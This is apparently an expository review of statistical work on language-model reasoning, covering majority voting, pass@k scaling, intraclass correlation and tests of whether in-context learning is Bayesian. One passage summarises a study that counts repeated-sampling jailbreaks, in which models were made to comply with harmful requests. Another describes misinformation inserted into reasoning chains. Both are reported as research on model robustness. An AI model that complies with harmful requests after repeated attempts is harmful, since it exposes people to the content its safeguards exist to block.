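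Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes correspond to phases such as breaking down a problem, putting together an answer, or getting stuck in a loop. But they fitted the equations to the network's activity, not to whether its answers were correct, so the main experiment doesn't show that any regime is a failure state. The clusters might partly reflect differences in topic or style between the benchmarks.

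In a second experiment, researchers gave Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT chains of about 50 steps with misinformation inserted, and asked after each step whether the false claim was true. The probability each network assigned to "true" tended either to stay close to 0 or to jump to nearly 1, which looks more like a switch than a gradual accumulation of noise. A version of the statistical model with three regimes predicted whether the network would end up accepting the claim, with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma. However, these failures came from deliberately misleading text, and both networks are much older than current reasoning models. Mistakes that a language model makes on its own mid-calculation may develop quite differently.

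## The distribution of answers across repeated attempts

Researchers can also ignore the steps and treat each attempt as an independent draw from a fixed distribution of answers. This lets them predict precisely what repeated attempts can and can't achieve.

### Majority voting

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting for chains of thought. Until then, researchers had usually generated a single chain at temperature zero. Majority voting requires no further training and no second model to judge the answers, and it improved the accuracy of all four language models tested.

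With more attempts, the vote settles on the modal answer. Whether this helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a language model answers two questions correctly 20% of the time each. On one question its errors are concentrated, with a single wrong answer at 50% and three others at 10% each. On the other its errors are scattered over eight wrong answers at 10% each. (The numbers are invented, and ties are broken at random.)

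| | Concentrated errors | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Modal answer | Wrong (50%) | Correct (20%) |
| Vote is correct with 1 attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Vote is correct with 3 attempts | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| Vote is correct with unlimited attempts | 0% | 100% |
| At least one of 10 attempts is correct | 89% | 89% |

Sampling more attempts reduces the randomness in the vote but doesn't change which answer is most probable. The vote therefore becomes more accurate when errors are scattered across many answers and the correct answer is the most probable, but less accurate when errors are concentrated on one wrong answer that is more probable than the correct one.

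How quickly the vote settles depends on the modal answer's lead. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that if there are m possible answers and the modal answer leads the runner-up by γ, a vote among n attempts returns the modal answer with a probability of at least

1 − (m − 1) × e^(−nγ²/2)

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gets a sharper result by treating the vote as a series of contests between two answers. Let u be the probability of the leading answer and v that of one rival. An attempt scores +1 if it gives the rival, −1 if it gives the leader and 0 otherwise, so the rival can win the vote only if the total score is at least zero. For any λ ≥ 0, the probability of that is at most the expected value of e^(λ × total), which equals

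(1 − u − v + v × e^λ + u × e^(−λ))^n

This expression is smallest when e^λ = √(u/v), which gives

p(rival ties or wins) ≤ [1 − (√u − √v)²]^n

On the scattered question, the simpler bound guarantees a correct vote with 95% probability after 1,016 attempts, and the sharper one after 294. Both figures are upper limits, so fewer attempts may be enough. On the concentrated question, the wrong answer leads by 30 percentage points, so the vote converges on it after far fewer attempts. After 50 attempts, the correct answer has at most a 3% chance of winning, although it has almost certainly appeared at least once.

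### The collision index

The collision index measures how concentrated the errors are. It is the probability that two independently drawn wrong answers to the same question are identical:

collision index = Σ over wrong answers a of (p(a) / (1 − s))²

where s is the probability of the correct answer. For the concentrated question this gives (0.5/0.8)² + 3 × (0.1/0.8)², or about 0.44. For the scattered question it gives 8 × (0.1/0.8)² = 0.125.

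Voting is usually more accurate when the collision index is lower. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) shows that splitting equally probable wrong answers into less probable ones makes voting more accurate without changing the success rate of a single attempt. It also gives a counterexample, a pair of distributions in which the one with the lower index has the lower voting accuracy.

In a simpler counterexample, the correct answer has a probability of 30%. If the wrong answers have 28%, 28% and 14%, the collision index of the wrong answers is 0.36, and the vote selects the correct answer given enough attempts. If instead one wrong answer has 35% and 35 others have 1% each, the index falls to 0.26, but the vote fails. With enough attempts, the outcome depends only on whether the most common wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, and an index that averages over all the wrong answers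 can miss this.

### Estimation error and model error

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, divide the error of repeated sampling into two parts. They treat an answer's share of the votes as an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. Its expected squared error is

p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²

where p is the answer's true probability under the language model, n is the number of attempts, and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the estimation error, which shrinks as attempts are added. The second is the model error, which doesn't depend on n.

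For both questions above, the correct answer has p = 0.2, so the estimation error is 0.16 with one attempt and 0.016 with ten, and the model error is 0.64. Yet voting fails on one question and succeeds on the other. Splitting the error this way describes how well a vote share measures confidence, but predicting the result of the vote also requires the probabilities of the other answers.

Zhou and colleagues consider the estimation error's 1/n decline slow. This affects voting less than the formula implies, because voting only has to put the top two answers in the correct order, and the chance of getting that order wrong falls exponentially with n.

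Zhou and colleagues' method replaces vote counts with the probabilities that the language model assigned to the chains it wrote. It counts identical chains once, adds up the probabilities for each answer, and discards answers with very low totals. On four sets of mathematics problems, it matched majority voting while using at most half as many samples. They argue that discarding answers can also reduce the model error. However, this can't remove a wrong answer that is the most probable, such as the 50% answer to the concentrated question.

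Li and colleagues found that higher temperatures lowered the accuracy of single attempts on mathematics problems but raised the accuracy that voting eventually reached, which was often highest near T = 1. Lower temperatures worked better with few samples, because the vote needs more samples to settle when the answers vary more. The limit that the modal answer sets on voting accuracy therefore depends on the prompt and temperature.

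### Coverage when questions differ in difficulty

Coverage, or pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. It matters most when someone can check the answers, for example by running a program against tests. Otherwise, a correct answer in the sample may go unused. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), majority voting was right in 78.4% of cases, while the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in 87.7%.

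If a language model answers one question correctly with probability θ, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)^k

A benchmark contains questions with different values of θ. Researchers often assume that these values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). Averaging the probability that all k attempts fail over this distribution gives

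pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B(a, b) is the beta function, the integral of θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1) from 0 to 1.

A benchmark with α = 1 and β = 9 has an average success rate of 10%. The density is 9(1 − θ)^8, and the average probability that all k attempts fail is the integral of 9(1 − θ)^(8+k), which is 9/(9 + k). The table compares this benchmark with one where every question has a success rate of exactly 10%.

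| Attempts | Coverage, Beta(1, 9) | Coverage, identical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.99997 |
| 1,000 | 0.991 | practically 1 |

Coverage is lower when questions differ in difficulty because extra attempts are wasted on easy questions and achieve little on the hardest ones. In this benchmark, nearly 9% of questions have a success rate below 1%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that any spread of success rates gives lower coverage than equal success rates with the same average.

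### The power law in coverage

In the example with identical questions, each additional attempt shrinks the failure rate by the same factor. In the Beta(1, 9) benchmark, the failure rate follows a power law for large k. It is approximately 9/k, so halving it takes about twice as many attempts. For a general Beta distribution, the failure rate falls in proportion to k^(−α), so halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, or four times as many when α = 0.5.

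Brown and colleagues had found such a pattern in 2024, when they sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how it could arise when the failure rate on any single question falls exponentially. They prove that, under mild conditions, the two facts are compatible in only one way. For coverage to follow

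−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

the density of success rates near zero must be proportional to θ^(b−1). (When coverage is close to 1, −log(pass@k) is almost equal to the failure rate.) The few questions with tiny success rates are the ones still unsolved after many attempts, and they determine the exponent.

Schaeffer and colleagues examined data from the Pythia language models on 128 mathematics problems, and from several commercial and open models on 159 harmful requests, where a success was a jailbreak, an attempt that got the model to comply with the request. The distributions of success rates had the tails that the theorem requires, except for Llama 3 8B's. That model complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no tail of very resistant requests, and its failure rate fell faster than a power law, as expected.

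This exception is good evidence for the explanation. The finding that failure rates on individual questions fell exponentially is weaker evidence, because the usual estimator calculates pass@k for a question from its number of successes alone, and so produces a nearly exponential curve even if the attempts aren't independent.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, used the Beta distribution to predict coverage from small samples. The common method fits a straight line to the logarithms of coverage and k. But the coverage estimates at different values of k aren't independent, because they come from the same attempts, and the power law may not yet hold at small k. Some of the common method's predictions exceeded 100%. Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted α and β directly to the number of successes on each question, and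 used more of their attempts on the hardest questions. Their predictions were closest to the true coverage, which they measured with 10,000 attempts per question.

The Beta distribution is still a convenient assumption, and Kazdan and colleagues point out that its predictions might be wrong even with unlimited data. For instance, it gives every question some chance of success, so it always predicts that coverage will approach 100%. But if a model can never solve 5% of the questions, coverage will stop at 95%.

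### Intraclass correlation and the effective number of samples

Two attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, because a question that is easy for one attempt is easy for the other. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this tendency across a set of questions. Score a correct attempt as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let s be the average success rate. Each score then has a variance of s(1 − s). Two attempts at a randomly chosen question both succeed with probability E[θ²], the average of θ² over the questions, so their covariance is E[θ²] − s², which is the variance of θ. Therefore

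ρ = Var(θ) / (s(1 − s))

For a Beta distribution this simplifies to 1/(α + β + 1), or 1/11 for the Beta(1, 9) benchmark. After one success, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is s + ρ(1 − s), or 18% here, compared with 10% for a question about which nothing is known. The chance is higher because a success is evidence that the question is easy, not because the attempts influence one another.

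This correlation reduces what repeated attempts contribute to an estimate of average accuracy. The variance of the number of successes in n attempts at a random question is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so the variance of the success fraction is

s(1 − s) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Independent attempts, each at a different question, would give s(1 − s)/n. The n attempts at one question are therefore worth only

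effective number of samples = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the equivalent number of independent attempts approaches 1/ρ. In the Beta(1, 9) benchmark, 10 attempts at a question are equivalent to 5.5 independent ones, 100 are equivalent to 10, and no number is equivalent to more than 11. Bay and Yearick, who took the formula from survey sampling, compare attempts at the same question to survey replies from members of the same household, which tend to be similar.

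The limit applies only to estimates of how well a model would do on a wider population of questions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish this from accuracy on the benchmark itself, which researchers can measure as precisely as they like by adding attempts. With M questions drawn independently from the population and N attempts at each, the variance of the measured average is

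Var(θ)/M + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(M × N)

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the effect of the first term by simulating 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with success rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The correct standard error was 0.073, but treating all 400 attempts as if they came from different tasks gave 0.025.

### Estimating accuracy and choosing an answer

The intraclass correlation limits how precisely a researcher can estimate accuracy, but it doesn't limit how often majority voting is right. That depends on the share of questions whose modal answer is correct. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) calculates this share on the assumption that wrong answers divide up their probability in the same proportions on every question. If the most common wrong answer accounts for a fraction c of all wrong answers, the correct answer is the most probable when θ > (1 − θ)c, or

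θ > c / (1 + c)

In the Beta(1, 9) benchmark, the share of questions with a success rate above x is (1 − x)^9. If the wrong answers are divided as in the scattered question, c is 0.125, and voting eventually gets 35% of the questions right. If they are divided as in the concentrated question, c is 0.625, and voting eventually gets only 1.3% right, compared with 10% for a single attempt. In both cases ρ is 1/11 and coverage approaches 100%, so a researcher who records only whether each attempt was correct can't tell how well voting will do.

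### Measured values

Bay and Yearick calculated these quantities from existing records of repeated attempts. Four of their results use Brown and colleagues' data, which contains 10,000 attempts at each problem in GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics). The fifth uses 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. They didn't calculate voting accuracy for Brown and colleagues' MATH data because their program for extracting answers couldn't read the mathematical expressions.

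| Model and benchmark | Single attempt | ρ | Limit 1/ρ | Coverage | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 0.93 | 0.41 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 0.27 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 0.98 | – |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 0.98 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

In every case, even unlimited attempts at one question provide less information about accuracy on similar questions than three independent attempts would. A researcher with a fixed budget should therefore make only two or three attempts at each question and use the rest of the budget for new questions.

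The limit on voting is clearest in the results for Llama 3.2 1B. Voting accuracy reached 0.45 after about 64 attempts and hardly changed after that, although coverage was 0.88. The model gave the correct answer in a majority of attempts on only 20% of the problems. So on most of the problems that voting got right, the correct answer was in the minority and won the vote because the errors were scattered across different answers.

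These 256 attempts were repeated in five separate sessions. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions almost exactly as much as chance would produce, and the correlation due to the session was only about 0.0007. This fits the assumption of a fixed answer distribution, though it is the expected result when the model, prompt and temperature stay the same. All five results come from Llama 3 models released in 2024, so the values for current reasoning models may be quite different.

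Milletarì and Kundu studied an agent based on Qwen-3.8-27b that attempted about 100 tasks in each of five business settings, such as booking and banking support. Its average success rate ranged from 46% to 64%, with standard errors of three to four percentage points. If there were at least 20 attempts per task, the standard errors imply an intraclass correlation of very roughly 0.35 to 0.7, similar to the values for mathematics.

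Further reinforcement learning raised this agent's success rate in every setting, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. But the difference in coverage between the two versions was no longer statistically significant with five attempts, and almost disappeared with 20. The version with further training was also more likely to succeed on all of several attempts. The training seems mainly to have raised the success rate on tasks that the agent could already sometimes solve.

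*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measured the intraclass correlation of agents with 64 attempts per question. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.66 at the second level and 0.30 at the harder third level. On 50 questions that required web searches, the correlation was 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more accurate. The paper interprets GPT-5's lower value as a sign of less stable answers.

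That interpretation is doubtful, because the intraclass correlation compares the variation between attempts at the same question with the variation between questions. An agent with a 95% success rate on every question would have an intraclass correlation of zero, even though two attempts at the same question would have the same outcome about 90% of the time. A more accurate agent can have a lower correlation simply because fewer questions are difficult for it.

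### Predictions about consistency

As in the pen question, the probability that two attempts agree is the sum of the squared answer probabilities, which is 0.32 for the concentrated question and 0.12 for the scattered one. The language model is therefore more consistent on the question that majority voting gets wrong. Agreement between attempts shows how concentrated the answer distribution is, and it indicates correctness only to the extent that the most probable answers tend to be correct.

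*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) also proves that the winning answer's share of the votes overestimates its true probability on average, because an answer can win partly by luck. With three attempts at the scattered question, for example, the winner always has at least a third of the votes, but no answer has a probability above 20%. The fraction of pairs of attempts that agree is an unbiased estimate of the sum of the squared probabilities.

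If success rates across questions follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a question that a model has answered correctly x times in n attempts has an expected success rate of (α + x)/(α + β + n) on the next attempt. In the Beta(1, 9) benchmark, a question that the model has failed ten times in a row has a 5% chance of success on the eleventh attempt, half the average for a new question. The order of earlier successes and failures should make no difference. These predictions don't apply if the model can see its earlier attempts and learn from them.

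Treating a model's answers as draws from a fixed distribution doesn't let us predict the effect of rewording a question, because answer counts for one wording don't show how much the distribution will change with another.

The counts don't show the cause of an error either. The wrong answer that appears in 50% of attempts at the concentrated question could come from a misunderstanding of the task, a phrase that is common in the training text, or an early mistake that the model rarely corrects in its chain of thought. To distinguish these causes, a researcher has to change the prompt, for example by adding examples that clarify the task, making the correct answer a less common word, or supplying the first few steps.

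## Whether language models update as Bayes' rule requires

Researchers rarely know a language model's prior, so they usually can't calculate what the model should predict under Bayes' rule. But some of the rule's requirements hold for any prior. The best-known test of these requirements uses data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of a coin.

### The martingale property

A sequence of observations is exchangeable if reordering the observations doesn't change its probability. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias, and a Bayesian predictor starts out treating every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the predictor gives heads on the next toss a probability of

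(h + 1) / (n + 2)

The sequence heads, heads, tails therefore has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Tails, heads, heads has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12.

If seven of the first ten tosses were heads, the predictor gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 2/3. After one more toss this will change to 9/13 if the coin lands heads and 8/13 if it lands tails. Weighting these by how likely the predictor considers them gives

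(2/3) × (9/13) + (1/3) × (8/13) = 2/3

Under the martingale property, which Bayes' rule implies for repeated tosses of a coin, the expected prediction after the next toss equals the current prediction. Suppose a predictor currently gives heads a probability of 2/3. Moving to 0.75 after heads and 0.60 after tails would violate the property, because the expected prediction would be 0.70. The predictor could then raise its probability of heads without new evidence, by simulating the next toss and predicting again.

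The general form of the property is

p(observation n + 1 = z | data) = p(observation n + k = z | data), for every k ≥ 1

where the data are the first n observations. A Bayesian who believes that the tosses are independent once the bias is known must satisfy this, because both sides equal the average bias under the current posterior. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti gives a converse for exchangeability: anyone whose predictions treat an endless sequence as exchangeable predicts like a Bayesian with some prior over a hidden variable. The martingale property is weaker than exchangeability, so a predictor can satisfy it without being Bayesian in this sense.

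A language model that writes coin tosses one at a time can't violate the law of total probability, because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the model's predictions drift as it writes, it gives later tosses a different probability of heads from earlier ones.

### Tests on GPT-4 and earlier models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a drug trial to illustrate the problem. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients. To decide whether to continue the trial, it repeatedly uses a language model to generate results for the other 50. If the model's predictions depend on which patient it generates first, the company's decision could depend on that arbitrary choice.

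Three experiments used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. Each model was given a list of observations and continued it many times.

| Data | Observations in the prompt | Observations generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses with 30%, 50% or 70% heads | 50 | 25 or 100 | Mostly passed with 25, except GPT-4; more violations with 100 |
| Numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by all models except GPT-3.5 |
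| Patients with or without a symptom and a disease, described in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

One test statistic compared the average of the generated values at early and late positions. Another measured what followed a particular value. After a generated head, for instance, the next toss and a much later toss should be equally likely to be heads. A model that tends to repeat its last toss could pass the first test and fail the second. The researchers applied the same procedure to a true Bayesian predictor and counted a violation when a language model's statistic fell outside that predictor's 95% range.

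Falck and colleagues kept the generated sequences short because a model with even a small chance of a lapse at each step would eventually fail on a long one. The failures with 100 tosses are therefore harder to interpret than the failures on normally distributed numbers, where the sequences were half as long as the prompt. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did worse on coin tosses than the largest GPT-3 model, and Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may be responsible.

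A third statistic measured uncertainty by how much estimates of the share of heads varied from one generated sequence to the next. With more observed tosses, a Bayesian becomes more certain of the coin's bias, so the estimates should move closer together. If the generated sequences grow in proportion to the data, four times as many observed tosses should roughly halve the spread. The spread shrank more slowly than this for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few observed tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

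All these models are now several generations old. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the martingale test on a somewhat newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice commonsense questions. They told the model to answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line, and calculated the exact probability of each option at every step. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. When they put five answers from ordinary, separate attempts into the prompt, most of the early drift disappeared.

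Kim and colleagues acknowledge that levelling off is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. The early drift matters most in practice, since users normally ask a question once. The researchers reduced this drift without losing accuracy by fine-tuning the model to keep its successive predictions consistent, so training can correct at least part of the violation.

### The reply from training data

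Hu and colleagues reply to Falck and colleagues that commercial training data may not satisfy their theorem's assumption. This is plausible because position often matters in ordinary text. For example, a list may be in order of importance, and the end of a story differs from its beginning. A Bayesian who suspected that a string of heads and tails came from such a source could give heads a different probability on the sixtieth toss than on the fifty-first, and would then fail the martingale test.

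A model that fails the test isn't making Bayesian predictions with a prior under which the order of observations is irrelevant. That kind of prior is right for coin tosses, so the failure is a real fault. But Falck and colleagues go too far in concluding that such a model isn't following "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning", because the test doesn't rule out priors under which order matters.

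However, the reply means that the theory predicts little about deployed systems. Any language model counts as Bayesian if researchers are free to choose the prior and the hidden variable. The hidden variable could even be the entire text that the model has yet to write. To make the claim testable, researchers have to specify the hidden variable and the prior without looking at the model's answers. They could do this for the small transformers that they trained themselves, but they can't for GPT-4.

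Researchers could test this reply by training otherwise identical networks on text with more or fewer exchangeable lists and checking whether the violations shrink as the training data come closer to the theorem's assumption.

### What order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability and ask how much worse their predictions are as a result. They measure this with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what came next. In bits, log loss is 1 if that probability was 50% and 2 if it was 25%.

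If b is the Bayesian prediction, q_g the language model's prediction when the examples are in order g, and q̄ the average of its predictions over all orders, then

average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J, with J ≥ 0

The left side is the expected extra log loss, compared with the Bayesian, from using one arbitrary order. J is the part of it that averaging over orders would save. If the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6 and a model says 0.5 for one order of the tosses and 0.7 for another, the averaged prediction is perfect. Using a single order costs about 0.03 bits per prediction, all of it due to J. (The numbers are invented.)

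In tests with 256 observations, Qwen2.5-7B's average loss per prediction was 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's on binary sequences and 0.039 bits higher on sequences of four symbols. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the differences were 0.011 and 0.022 bits. To avoid infinite losses, the researchers mixed each prediction with a uniform distribution, which they gave 1% of the weight.

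These losses are small, but they still allow noticeable order effects. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between predictions for two orders is at most twice the extra loss, measured in natural-log units. For a loss of 0.020 bits, this allows a typical difference of up to 17 percentage points in the probability of heads. Such differences add little to log loss when the outcome is uncertain.

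The model could also achieve a small loss just by counting symbols. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared its predictions with a plug-in estimate, which treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The table shows how much closer Qwen2.5-7B's order-averaged predictions for sequences of four symbols were to the Bayesian predictions than to those of two simpler rules.

| Observations | Distance from Bayesian (bits) | Advantage over observed frequencies | Advantage over add-one rule |
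|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.762 | 0.012 |
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.084 | 0.004 |
| 64 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 256 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The advantage over observed frequencies is large only when there are few data. With four observations, at least one symbol was missing in 98% of the sequences, and the plug-in estimate gives a missing symbol zero probability. Much of the 0.762 bits may therefore arise just because the model allows for outcomes it hasn't seen. The add-one rule, which adds one to every count, also allows for them, and the model was hardly any closer to the Bayesian predictor than to this rule. But the add-one rule is itself Bayesian, and extends the coin predictor's (h + 1)/(n + 2) to more outcomes. So the results rule out a naive use of frequencies but don't identify a particular prior.

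Linear regression is a harder test because the Bayesian prediction must allow for uncertainty about the fitted line, which the plug-in estimate ignores. With four examples, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the plug-in estimate in 95% of cases. They were still not close to it, at a distance of 0.77 bits, compared with 1.43 bits from the plug-in estimate. With 100 examples, the distance from the Bayesian prediction fell to 0.13 bits.

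There is also some evidence about the internal calculation. Chlon and colleagues could read the counts of symbols almost perfectly from the activity of Qwen2.5-7B. When they took the part of the activity that encoded the counts from one prompt and transplanted it into another, they restored 85% to 88% of the difference between the predictions for the two prompts, so the network uses the counts as well as storing them.

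### Positional encoding

Transformers need a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's position in the text. To test whether this encoding makes predictions depend on the order of the examples, Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each example. Qwen2.5-7B could still use the order of tokens within an example but had less information about where the example came in the list. The variance of its predictions across orders fell by a factor of about 21. The predictions also became slightly worse, which suggests that the model depends on position numbers to process text normally. In a task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66 in natural-log units.

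They also trained small transformers on coin tosses with four kinds of positional encoding and with none. The order of the tosses had no effect beyond rounding error in the models without an encoding, as the network's design guaranteed. Predictions did vary with order in the models that had one, but the variance was at most about a millionth. The variance for Qwen2.5-7B was around 0.005, thousands of times larger. The tasks were not identical, but this gap suggests that an encoding makes order effects possible and that training on ordinary text, where position matters, makes them large.

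How much order dependence harms predictions varies with the model and the task. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, averaging over 16 orders of the examples hardly improved the log loss of Qwen2.5-7B and had no significant effect on its accuracy. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, the model got 319 wrong in every order. On questions that included pieces of evidence to read, averaging reduced log loss per token ten times as much for Qwen2.5-7B as for Llama 3.1 8B.

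In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) try to separate uncertainty that more data could remove from randomness in the data themselves. This requires predictions that are at least approximately exchangeable, so they average the model's predictions over shuffled examples. They also apply the martingale property directly, by discarding any invented question that would change the model's average prediction too much when added to the prompt. Their method makes a language model behave more like a Bayesian, but the researchers do the averaging, and it is absent when a user sends a single prompt.

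### Task vectors in small transformers

If a network keeps a posterior over tasks, researchers should be able to find it in the network's internal activity. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from known tasks. In one experiment, each task was a biased die. In the others, it was a linear function or a Markov chain, a process in which each symbol depends on the one before.

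For each task, they computed a task vector, the network's average activity on long sequences from that task minus its average over all tasks. They found that the activity at any point was approximately

overall average + Σ over tasks k of β_k × (task vector k) + (vector for the current token)

where the weights β_k are never negative and add up to 1. With three tasks, the weights closely followed the exact posterior as the network read more of a sequence. After a few rolls of a die, for example, the activity lay between the vectors of the dice that could plausibly have produced them, and it moved towards the right one as the rolls accumulated.

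The researchers then replaced the weights with random ones. The network's predictions moved towards the mixture of tasks that the new weights described, so the task vectors affect what the network predicts. The relationship held best in the middle layers. In the last two layers of the network trained on Markov chains, the formula explained only 52% to 60% of the variation.

A posterior over known tasks is of limited use on an unfamiliar one. If a network has been trained on only three dice, and none of them shows a six more than half the time, no mixture of the three can match a die that shows a six 90% of the time. Yan and colleagues found that how a network handles an unfamiliar task depends on the variety of tasks in its training. They gave three main tasks 90% of the training data and divided the rest among a varying number of minor tasks. Networks trained with few minor tasks treated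 unfamiliar sequences largely as mixtures of the main tasks. Networks trained with many came to rely on statistics of the sequence itself, such as how often each face had come up, and represented these statistics in directions nearly at right angles to the task vectors.

They removed each set of directions in turn to confirm that the two sets have different functions, and measured the percentage of the benefit of reading the context that was lost. A loss above 100% means the network did worse than if it had learned nothing from the context.

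| Experiment | Task vectors removed: main tasks | Task vectors removed: unfamiliar tasks | Other directions removed: main tasks | Other directions removed: unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear functions | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

This is an internal counterpart to the distinction Mao and colleagues draw between recognising a skill and learning one. The networks may still be Bayesian on unfamiliar tasks, because a Bayesian who considered every possible die equally likely would also end up predicting from the observed frequencies. Yan and colleagues say the behaviour may be inference with such a broad prior.

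The pattern did not hold for sequences with hidden strings of balanced brackets, where the network has to track which brackets are still open. No short summary of the text is enough for this, and the network's activity didn't settle around a fixed vector for each task. Ordinary language also has long-range structure, so it is unclear how far the result applies to large language models.

Some evidence suggests that pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters update as Bayes' rule requires. When Llama 3.1 8B was given up to 128 statements by one of three personas, the weight on the right persona rose from one third to 0.95. But nobody can calculate the exact posterior for such statements, so the rise shows that the model gathers evidence but not that it weighs the evidence correctly.

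### Probability judgments in current models

Other researchers ask models for probabilities directly and check whether the answers are compatible. Each answer comes from a separate prompt, so nothing guarantees that the answers obey even the law of total probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) lists some contradictions from Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was allowed little reasoning. The model gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate chat, a 55% chance that someone who was not a Democrat would win. Someone who paid 50p and 55p for bets on these outcomes, each returning £1 if it won, would be certain to lose 5p. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The paper's examples were selected, so they don't show how often such contradictions occur.

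Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, tested whether models follow the law of total probability when estimating facts about populations. If a model estimates that 60% of people under 40 and 30% of older people hold some opinion, and that the two groups are equally large, it should estimate 45% for everyone. The researchers repeatedly split populations into smaller groups, asked models for an estimate for each group, and combined the answers. They found that violations of the law were widespread among frontier models in several subject areas. When models answered as particular kinds of people, the combined estimates were often closer to human survey data than direct estimates for the whole population. The researchers call this the macro fallacy, meaning that a model can have the relevant information about the groups but fail to use it when asked about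 the whole.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, applied the same law to hidden variables that a model must infer from records. For example, a prompt might contain the track record of a news source that could be careful or careless. If a model gives a 70% chance that the source is careful, and considers its report 90% likely to be true in that case and 50% otherwise, the report should be true with a probability of

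0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer with the combined one. The numbers here are invented. Among the seven models, the two answers differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gaps.

Some of these gaps are only noise from the wording, so Potash asked a subset of the questions in three equivalent forms. If r_i is the average gap for question i over the three wordings and σ² is the variance between wordings, the persistent part is

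√(average over i of r_i² − σ²/3)

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps overall. Most of GLM's gap came from wording, and the persistent part was not clearly different from zero. Gemini's persistent part was much larger, so rephrasing the question would not remove its contradictions. Potash also found persistent gaps for Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and a small one for GPT-6.1 Sol.

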